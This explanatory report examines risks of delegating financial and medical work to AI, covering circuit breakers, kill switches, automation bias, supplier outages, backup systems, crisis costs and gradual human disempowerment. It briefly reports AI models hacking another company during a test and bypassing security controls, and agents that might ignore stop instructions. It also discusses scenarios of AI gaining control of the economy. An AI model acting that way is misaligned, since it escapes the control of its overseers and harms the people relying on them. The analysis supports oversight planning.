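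Using several suppliers would help only if their models missed different cancers. The same study cites three other models with almost identical overall accuracy, but models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Someone would have to compare their results patient by patient, as researchers have done with LLMs' answers to exam questions.

Shared software could therefore make medical errors as correlated as those of trading agents, but medicine lacks feedback through prices. The harm from a faulty cancer model grows with the number of patients it screens and stops growing when hospitals stop using it. Hospitals would then need enough radiologists who had kept their skills.

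### What carries over to finance

The ability to recognize patterns seems to carry over to the economy. Finding an unusual payment among millions takes much the same skill as finding a suspicious shadow among thousands of mammograms. Reading a company's accounts, checking whether a loan application is complete and matching invoices to deliveries are similar jobs, with many examples and answers that someone can check. Epic's experience suggests that each bank should still test a model on its own customers before relying on it.

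For a financial crisis, a test would have to combine three things: rare events, other participants who react, and errors that can spread.

| Test | Rare or unfamiliar cases | Others react | Errors can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Few | No | No |
| Simulated diagnosis | Many | No | No |
| Data-center cooling | Few | No | No |
| KataGo against its attackers | Many | Yes, within fixed rules | No |
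| Record-breaking weather | Many | No | No |
| Payments agent | Only as stated odds | No | No |

None of these tests combines all three, so even perfect scores on them would not show that AI can be trusted in a market panic. Go comes closest to testing reactions, and the Go program lost badly once an opponent searched for its weaknesses.

MAI-DxO did very well on rare diseases, which is some reason to think a strong general model may cope with rare financial events too. Current models can apply what they have read to situations they have not met before. However, a disease that one doctor sees once in a career may fill hundreds of medical journal articles, and a model can also learn from good accounts of past bank runs. A run in which AI agents manage the cash of most large banks has never happened, so neither a model nor a human treasurer has any record of one to study.

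Aldasoro and Desai suggest gathering some evidence by putting many AI agents into a full simulation of a payment system and seeing whether they cause gridlock. Researchers could then cut off one bank's payments and count how many other banks stopped paying. They could run the test with agents built on one model and again with agents built on several, and compare both results with those of human cash managers facing the same shock.

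## Whether a failing system can be stopped and replaced in time

Dependence on AI is much less dangerous if people can switch off a failing system and get its work done another way. The pension fund in the earlier examples could stop its trading agent within seconds and keep its shares for a week, but a bank that stops its payment software has to find another way to pay people by that afternoon.

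Stock exchanges have the most experience with stopping, because they have had rules for halting trading automatically since 1988.

### How trading halts work

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. The main US breaker stops trading across the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

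The exchanges found these levels by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first halt came in October 1997, when the Dow was down only 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the Dow kept falling, and after another 24 minutes a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges decided that the triggers were too sensitive and raised the lowest one to 10%. The 2010 flash crash did not cause a halt because the fall was only about 9%, and the exchanges then lowered the trigger to 7%.

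The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a separate rule for individual shares, called "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a set price range. For a big company, the limits are normally 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

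These rules apply to people and software alike, and nobody has to work out what went wrong before the halt begins.

### Whether the halts of March 2020 helped

The US market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors realized how much damage COVID-19 would do.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
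| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market and did no harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. But the group consisted of the exchanges and a financial industry regulator, advised by large trading firms, so its members were partly judging their own rules. Prices were also moving unusually fast when the halts began and might have settled without them.

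*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also reports favorable but more mixed results. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling quotes was wider, but the halts increased trading and especially encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that selling pressure eased after the halts.

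Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports Chen's view that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as the index approached the trigger. Share prices were falling because the pandemic was very bad news. Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading before they halt a market.

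The halts also did not stop trading in share index futures immediately. Staff at the futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Investors traded roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime. This did little harm in 2020, but software that trades within fractions of a second can make many trades in a minute.

### When investors rush to sell before a halt

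A trading halt can worsen the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose an investor has bought shares with borrowed money and the index is down 6%. If trading halts at 7%, she will be unable to sell however bad the news gets, so she may sell now. Other investors think the same way, and their sales push the index towards the 7% trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behavior and tests the model on US futures trades from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile as the market approached the trigger, and the increase was steepest close to it. This supports the model, but markets are often volatile during large falls even without a breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the breaker caused.

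On January 1, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed it for the day after a 7% move. On January 4, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, the first halt began at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed at 9:58, after about a minute of trading. The regulator abandoned the circuit breaker after four trading days, during which the market lost more than 10%.

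*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the Chinese index approached the level that would trigger a circuit breaker, but ordinary volatility did not rise. The study found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index also made a large move but there was no breaker. That comparison makes the breaker a more likely cause, but the evidence comes from only two days of halts.

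China's regulator said the stock market circuit breaker did more harm than good but was not the main reason for the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The design was poor because, after the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. The US circuit breaker in 1997 had much the same flaw.

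South Korea's breaker has wider gaps, with triggers at falls of 8%, 15% and 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The halt on November 6 was the tenth of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). The main index was down 8.7% at its lowest that day and closed 6% down, so there was no rush to the second trigger (International Business Times, *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*).

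Despite the halts, the Korean index was 48% below its June peak by November 23, according to International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). Investors had become more pessimistic about spending on AI, and a 20-minute pause gave them no reason to reconsider.

A halt is therefore most useful when prices have fallen because buyers have briefly disappeared, as in the flash crash, when a five-second pause brought them back. If investors think the lower price is right, a halt only delays their sales. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as poorly understood and understudied, which seems fair even though most large markets rely on them.

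### Why reopening can be harder than stopping

On August 24, 2015, US markets halted trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Prices were already falling before the market opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) notes that the most heavily traded fund, which tracks the S&P 500, was down more than 5% by the open.

Many of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders value such a fund using the prices of the shares it owns. Nearly half of those shares did not start trading at the opening of the New York Stock Exchange because of safeguards against a crash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders could not value the funds, prices plunged, and the single-stock rule kept pausing trading.

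A second safeguard then slowed the recovery. One exchange limited how far a fund's price could move when trading reopened. Suppose a fund worth $50 falls to $35, and the limit is 10% at each reopening. Its price can rise to at most $38.50, then $42.35, then $46.59, and can't return to $50 until the fourth reopening. If each pause lasts five minutes, the fund stays underpriced for 20 minutes while willing buyers wait. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that these limits restricted how quickly funds could rebound and left many orders unfilled.

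ICI, the trade body for US investment funds, concluded that the rules had worked well for halting trading but not for restarting it, partly because each exchange had its own procedure. A kill switch for AI would have the same problem, so regulators would have to decide in advance which systems restart first, at what prices, and who checks that the fault is gone.

### Kill switches for one firm and for a whole market

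A firm's kill switch cancels the orders its software has placed and blocks new ones. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, and to know which algorithm placed each one.

Stopping a program and canceling its orders works well for a fault like Knight Capital's, in which one firm's program sends orders that nobody wanted. But it doesn't reverse completed trades. By the time Knight stopped its program, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it still had to close those positions. They would have been smaller if Knight had stopped the program sooner.

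The switch also has to be somewhere the AI agent cannot interfere with it. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and that other models have bypassed security controls. A stop instruction that works only if the agent obeys it is therefore not enough, but an exchange or a bank's payment system can reject orders from an agent that ignores the instruction.

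In her June speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of a much broader switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested exploring the option through simulations and announced no plan to build one. Seers, who reported the speech for Reuters, saw it as part of a possible shift in the Bank's position, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

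Some exchanges already stop certain automated orders while other trading continues. South Korea's "sidecar" suspends program trading for five minutes when index futures fall by 5% for at least a minute (The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). On March 4, 2026, after an 8% fall and a market-wide halt, Thailand's exchange asked its member firms to stop sending automated program orders until the market closed, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026).

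A switch aimed at faulty AI would be harder to design, because an exchange would have to know which orders came from which models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, recognizes part of this problem. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority. Even if every order sent by an AI model were correctly labeled, the switch would miss orders that human traders copy from a model's recommendations.

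Switching off AI traders could also make a fall worse. Suppose there are orders to sell 100,000 shares and to buy 80,000.

| Orders from AI agents | Orders left after the switch | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 to sell, 20,000 to buy | 40,000 to sell, 60,000 to buy | Buyers now outnumber sellers |
| 40,000 to sell, 50,000 to buy | 60,000 to sell, 30,000 to buy | The shortage of buyers grows from 20,000 to 30,000 |

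A regulator would need to know which case it faced, probably within seconds. In the second case, an ordinary trading halt for everyone would be safer than shutting off only the AI systems. An AI-only switch could also create its own magnet effect if agents learned to sell before regulators used it.

### Why people cannot approve everything

Firms could avoid some emergencies by having a person check each action before an AI agent takes it. Many still work roughly this way. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. But 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had some with conditional autonomy and 2% had some with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter.

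Breeden thinks having a person involved in every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. The arithmetic supports her. If a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take 167 hours, a full working day for 21 people. A bank that had to hire them would lose much of the benefit of automation, and its competitors might skip the checks.

The people checking the software would also tend to trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

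The mammogram experiment probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the radiologists had seen the software perform well and had no way to question it. But a bank employee approving her four-hundredth payment of the day has even less reason to look closely. After thousands of correct suggestions, agreeing quickly is usually sensible, which makes the rare mistake easy to miss.

A bank could reserve human review for the few actions that would do the most damage. It might hold any payment of more than $1 million to a new recipient until someone has called the customer. If there are 50 such payments a day, spending 12 minutes on each would take 10 hours of staff time. The check has to happen before the money leaves because, as Nagaraj and Lee's model illustrates, a later review cannot undo an irreversible transfer. Many small payments could still add up to a large loss, so the bank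 would also need to limit the total an agent can send in an hour.

### What happened when a shared supplier failed

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed.

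Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, so they could not download a fix. Technicians had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete a file. Some also had to find a long recovery key to unlock each computer's disk. It took about ten days to get 99% of the affected software running again.

Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, including more than $1 billion for banks. The damage depended heavily on how well each company could recover. American Airlines was flying fairly normally within a day or two, but Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-assignment software could not catch up with the changes.

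The simplest remedy would have been to release the update gradually. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the rest would have been fine. The company has since adopted staged releases for this kind of update. AI companies could do the same with a new model, but a subtle change in a trading agent's judgment might not show up in the first hour, or even the first month.

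Outages at cloud providers are usually shorter, because the provider can repair its own machines. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted apps and websites around the world, including those of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain. Two copies of an automated program fell out of sync and deleted the internet address of an important database. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other systems had built up backlogs, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

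AI companies can also lock themselves out of their own systems. In December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the system controlling its servers. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the overloaded system to remove the software. The outage disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for more than four hours. An outage like that could be much more serious for a bank whose agents manage its cash than for one that uses a model to summarize documents.

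### How many firms depend on the same suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked UK finance firms in 2024 which outside companies supplied their AI. The three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The later Cambridge survey also found heavy reliance on a few companies, but its questions were different, so the two surveys can't be compared to show a trend.

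Both surveys don't count some of the dependence, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from the big cloud companies. A bank with two model suppliers may still depend on one cloud company.

A second supplier is less useful if everyone needs it at once. Suppose one company handles half of all demand for AI, and its competitors handle the other half while running at 80% of their capacity. At full capacity the competitors could handle 62.5% of total demand, so they have room for another 12.5%. If the large company fails, they can take on only a quarter of its work, even if every customer has signed a contract with a second supplier and tested the switch.

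Regulators could ask suppliers to reserve capacity for payments, hospitals and other essential services. Firms could also keep a smaller model on their own computers for the most important tasks. It would not have to match the best models if it only had to keep wages and bills paid for a few days.

### Whether people could take over the work

People are the oldest fallback, but they may lose their skills while the software does the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began in late 2021 to use AI to highlight possible growths. The clinics' 19 doctors were all experienced and still did some examinations without AI.

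| Type of examination | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If the cause was a loss of skill, the skill faded quickly.

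But nobody assigned the patients or doctors at random, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection in randomized trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference.

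A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months. Both groups would then look for growths in the same set of recorded examinations without AI. This would show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just seen different patients. Banks could run the same experiment with loan officers, using old applications for loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

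A bank may lose more of its ability to schedule payments by hand when staff leave than when they get out of practice. A cash manager who has not done it for five years might relearn it in a week. But if the bank has replaced her whole department, nobody is left to relearn it, and new employees may never have done the work. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to give pilots more practice at flying by hand.

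Even skilled staff cannot take over from a failed system if there is too much work to do by hand. Suppose a bank normally makes a million payments a day and has 50 people who can each process 20 an hour by hand. In an eight-hour day they can make 8,000 payments, less than 1% of the usual number. The bank would have to decide in advance which payments come first, such as those for hospital supplies and wages, and it would need other technology for most of the rest.

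### Back-up systems and rebuilding from nothing

Breeden asked whether regulators should require important firms to keep completely separate back-up systems, or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal". She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions. Each measure would help with a different kind of failure.

A back-up is useful only if the fault that disables the main system does not also disable the back-up. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight in 1996. The back-up failed first, and the main one failed from the same software error less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket was destroyed within a minute of launch.

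Suppose a bank's main system has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure, and its back-up fails to start 5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.05%. But if one in four failures of the main system also disables the back-up, the chance is

1% × [0.25 + (0.75 × 0.05)] = 0.29%

or nearly six times as high. Buying a third system of the same design would do little to lower it. A simpler system with different software, run by a different supplier, would help much more.

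Even a separate system can inherit bad data. Banks often copy every transaction to the back-up immediately, so if an attacker or a faulty agent changes customers' balances, the back-up soon has the wrong balances too. This is when a bank might have to rebuild from bare metal, which usually means starting with computers that have no software on them. The bank would have to:

1. Disconnect the damaged system so that it cannot affect the new one.
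2. Install software from copies that it knows are clean.
3. Restore customers' records from before the damage began.
4. Add the transactions made since then, using records held by other banks and the payment system.
5. Check that the totals agree, then reconnect.

The fourth step could be very slow. If the damage began at midnight and the bank noticed at noon, it would have to reconstruct twelve hours of transactions. If an attacker had been altering records for three weeks, the last clean copy would be three weeks old.

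UK supervisors have been encouraging the largest banks to examine such plans, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). That report uses "bare metal" for a system independent of the bank's main one and ready to take over, which is closer to a separate back-up. The difference matters to customers because a system that is already running could take over in minutes, while rebuilding one might take days.

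### Ukraine's shared bank branches

Ukraine has tried the third idea, in which banks help replace one another. Its central bank launched Power Banking in December 2022, when Russian attacks on the electricity grid were causing long blackouts. Banks equipped selected branches with generators or batteries, back-up internet connections and extra cash. The network grew from more than a thousand branches to over two thousand. During a blackout, these branches provide basic services, and people can withdraw cash there even if their own bank's nearest branch is closed.

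This example is encouraging because competing banks managed to organize it during a war. It also relies on a small set of essential services, which are much easier to keep going than a bank's full range of services. However, it was designed for a loss of power, and the banks' records generally remained intact. If a cyberattack had destroyed one bank's records, other banks would not have known how much money its customers had.

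Banks could prepare for an outage at one bank by agreeing on an emergency allowance. For example, the other banks might give each of its customers up to $200 a day and settle the bill later. Some people would take more than they had in their accounts, but the loss per customer would be small and most people could still buy food. If the outage affected every bank at once, the allowance would have to be paid in cash or through a payment system that did not depend on any of them.

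### What people can stop and what drills would reveal

Whether people can step in depends mostly on how fast the damage spreads and whether they can reverse it.

| Failure | Can people stop it in time? | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's software sends bad orders | Usually | Order limits, and a switch the software cannot override |
| Buyers briefly disappear | Often | An automatic halt and a good way to reopen |
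| Investors sell because of real bad news | They can only delay it | Enough capital, and loans from the central bank |
| A supplier sends out a faulty update | Only on computers it has not reached | Gradual releases and a different back-up |
| An agent makes payments that nobody can reverse | No | Limits and checks before the money leaves |
| Staff have forgotten how to do the work | Not within hours | Regular practice |

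Firms can test their readiness by switching systems off on purpose. In a useful drill, a bank would turn off its main AI system without warning the staff who depend on it. It would record how long they took to notice, how many payments they could make without it, and how many mistakes they made. It would then switch the system back on and check that no payment had gone out twice.

Existing drills are often less demanding. US exchanges test their market-wide circuit breaker four times a year. After March 2020, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part at least once a year and confirm that they can process the halt and send orders afterwards. But under the recommended wording, a firm that tried to do these things and failed would still meet the requirement.

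Drills also need to involve many firms at the same time. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely and to get better at testing for it. If forty banks each practice switching to the same emergency supplier on different weekends, every drill might succeed because the supplier only has to take on one extra bank at a time. A joint drill would test whether the supplier can serve all forty at once.

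## How large the losses could be and how to weigh them against the gains

Warnings about an AI catastrophe in the economy range from an afternoon of stock market losses to the end of human control over production. They are easier to compare on a single scale.

| Level | Example | Size of the loss | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief market fall | The flash crash of 2010 | Small once prices recover | Mostly, within hours or days |
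| Failed firm | Knight Capital, which needed a rescue | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The owners can't, but the economy barely notices |
| Financial crisis | 2008 | Roughly 20–160% of a year's GDP | Largely, over several years |
| Breakdown across sectors | Power, phones and payments fail together for weeks | Depends mostly on how long it lasts | They can repair the systems, but some people may have died |
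| Lasting loss of human control | People no longer influence what the economy produces | GDP might even rise | Perhaps never |

Only the last two levels could count as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

### What financial crises have cost

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, collected estimates of what banking crises cost when it was deciding how much capital banks should hold after 2008. Its *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010) found that a country has a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, an annual probability of 4–5%. GDP typically falls 9–10% from its peak, but the total cost depends mainly on whether GDP ever returns to its pre-crisis path.

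The median loss is 19% of a year's GDP in studies that assume a full recovery, and 158% in studies that allow for permanent damage. Across all comparable studies it is 63%. Even a small permanent loss adds up to a large total. If GDP stays 3% below its old path forever, and economists discount future losses by 5% a year, the total is

3% × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + …) = 3% × 21 = 63%

With a discount rate of 2.5%, the same crisis would cost 123%.

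Estimates for the 2008 crisis are higher. The economist Andrew Haldane put the loss at 90% to 350% of 2009 world GDP, depending on how much of the damage proved permanent. Later work by Laurence Ball implies a loss of about 180% of pre-crisis GDP across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements*.

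These figures could be too high. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, a review of later research, notes that some studies count only the harm beyond the recession that would have happened anyway, and find considerably smaller losses. It also cites an annual crisis probability of 2.6% for 1977–2015. But governments spent heavily to contain most of the crises in the data, and the damage would probably have been worse if they hadn't.

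A loss of 158% of a year's GDP is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is equivalent to GDP being 7.5% lower forever. An economy growing at 2% a year would be about four years behind where it would have been. A loss of ten years' GDP would mean losing nearly half of all output forever. In most studies, the worst single crisis cost three to five times the average, so a few countries may have come fairly close to losing ten years' GDP. But these estimates can be too high if they treat an unsustainable boom as the normal path.

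### From a network failure to a financial crisis

Cecchetti and colleagues fear a chain of events that includes a network failure stopping payments, and that part has already happened without AI. In July 2022 a faulty network update at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, cut off more than 12 million customers. It also disabled Interac, the national debit card network, so shops with power and stock could not take debit cards.

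Suppose an AI system that balances a country's power grid makes a mistake and blacks out several cities. Phone masts run on batteries for a few hours and then stop. Card terminals and cash machines lose their connections. The banks' computer centers still have diesel generators, but fuel stations cannot take payment from the truck drivers who deliver the diesel. By evening, some banks have not paid what they owe. Other banks cannot tell whether these banks are short of money or just disconnected, so they stop lending to them, and the technical fault becomes a financial crisis.

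The cost in GDP could still be modest. If half of all economic activity stopped for a month, the direct loss would be about 4% of a year's GDP, much less than the loss from a typical banking crisis. But GDP is a poor measure of this harm, because a diabetic who cannot get insulin for a month may die. The economic loss could approach ten years' GDP only if the damage continued long after the power came back, for example through war or famine.

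### An economy that no longer needs people

People could also lose control of the economy without any outage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them.

People influence the economy deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by working and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, which they get mostly from working. Governments depend on people too. They educate citizens partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and avoid enraging them partly because they need police and soldiers who will obey orders.

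If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, workers would stop earning money. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want, and governments would have less reason to listen to them. Competition would be enough to cause this, even without a plot or a disobedient AI system, because any company that kept people in charge would lose business to rivals that didn't.

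Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people are comfortable but have little influence. If human spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, with AI systems and AI-run companies buying most of the output, people's share of spending would fall from 70% to 1.4%, and few companies would care what people wanted. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. The paper compares these people's position to that of cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

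The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar comparison in an interview with *The Economist* in August 2026. He said that finance controls the lives of cows and chickens that have no idea it exists, and that people will probably be in the same position in ten years. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI* reports that he considers it almost inevitable that people will hand control of the financial system to powerful AI. But Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports that he also said an AI takeover is "not inevitable".

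The accounts of the interview contain no evidence for the ten-year figure, and the comparison with animals is too strong. Most people already have little idea how their pension fund invests, but unlike animals, they can vote, sue or move their money. Human control would be in much greater danger if regulators, judges and financial experts could not understand the system either.

### Whether people would let it happen

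Critics reply that people can lose their wages without losing their income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of self-described rough notes, points out that people would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers corporations run by AI, adds that people could still vote and regulate AI. Taxing AI might also do less economic damage than taxing people, because AI systems may not respond by working less.

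This is a strong objection as long as governments protect people's property and share out the taxes. But if a government seizes people's savings, workers can still earn a wage and threaten to stop working, while people who live entirely on dividends or benefits can't. Kulveit and colleagues add that if governments distribute the income from AI, citizens will depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them for taxes.

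Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, which gives some idea of what might happen. Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and it still taxes its workers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone. If AI systems do what their owners want, the people who run the leading governments and AI companies have strong reasons to keep their own power, so the essay predicts that power will end up with a small group. Everyone outside that group could lose influence as permanently as they would under rule by AI.

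Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for leaving out conflict. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, even though people who feel threatened organize and fight back. He expects serious disruption to begin while people are still anticipating very powerful AI.

Resistance would work best early, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance and automated security forces could make later protests easier to suppress. Jedlička's point is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power without resisting, but their resistance could still fail.

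A slow change should also leave time to respond, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem much better once it is under way. But the early signs could be misleading. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. A government that waited for wages to fall before responding could be acting very late.

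The source of the money for automation matters as well as wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes between what machines can do, whether automation can fund its own growth, and whether people still have jobs. Suppose a country has to invest $100 billion a year to keep automating, and the owners of its machines reinvest $80 billion of their profits. The other $20 billion comes from workers' savings, so the owners still need the workers as investors. Once the owners can supply the full $100 billion, automation can continue without the workers' money, even if millions of them still have jobs.

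*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish or incompetent. But even people who were happy with an AI-run economy would need enough control to change it if it stopped serving them.

No one has a reliable estimate of how likely this kind of disempowerment is. The proposed mechanism is believable, but no society has yet been able to do without human work.

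### Why the slow route is different from a crash

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control has no single responsible AI system or defining event. A trading halt could not stop it, because it can happen without prices falling. The multiplier used for market crashes does not help predict it either.

Evidence about one of these dangers is therefore weak evidence about the other. If trading agents turned out to be very good at calming panics, there would be less reason to fear a crash, but banks might hand over control faster. Proof that trading agents make the same mistakes would barely help us predict whether governments will still need taxpayers in 2050.

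A crash could still speed up the slow loss of control. Mint reports Harari's suggestion that AI will create ever more complex financial products and that, after a big crash, bewildered policymakers may have no choice but to follow its instructions. They would hand over control during an emergency, with little time to consider how to get it back.

### When the gains cancel the losses

For losses that people can measure in money, the basic calculation is simple. Delegation breaks even when

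added yearly probability of the loss = yearly gain ÷ size of the loss

Suppose delegating more economic decisions to AI makes GDP 0.3% higher each year than it would otherwise be. If delegation also raised the yearly probability of a crisis costing 60% of GDP by 0.5 percentage points, the added expected loss would cancel the gain, since 0.5% × 60% = 0.3%. For a crisis costing ten years' GDP, an increase of 0.03 points, or about one chance in 3,300 each year, would be enough. The Basel Committee used the same arithmetic for bank capital, valuing each percentage-point cut in the yearly probability of a crisis at about 0.6% of GDP a year.

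Estimates of the gain from AI vary widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that it would raise world GDP by 7% over a similar period. If the gains build up steadily, the average gain over the decade is about half the final gain. The table treats Acemoglu's productivity gain as an equal gain in GDP.

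| Estimate | Average yearly gain | Break-even for a crisis costing 60% of GDP | Break-even for a loss of ten years' GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.3% | 0.5 points | 0.03 points |
| Acemoglu | 0.35% | 0.6 points | 0.035 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 5.8 points | 0.35 points |

Both forecasts predate today's much more capable models, so Acemoglu's is probably too low. If Goldman Sachs is right, AI would be worth having even if it doubled the frequency of ordinary banking crises. Ordinary crises are therefore a fairly weak argument against using AI at all. The case against using AI is much stronger if it also adds even a small chance of a far larger loss.

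AI could also prevent more crises than it causes, as optimists expect. There would then be no trade-off between its benefits and the risk of ordinary crises.

### When nobody knows the odds

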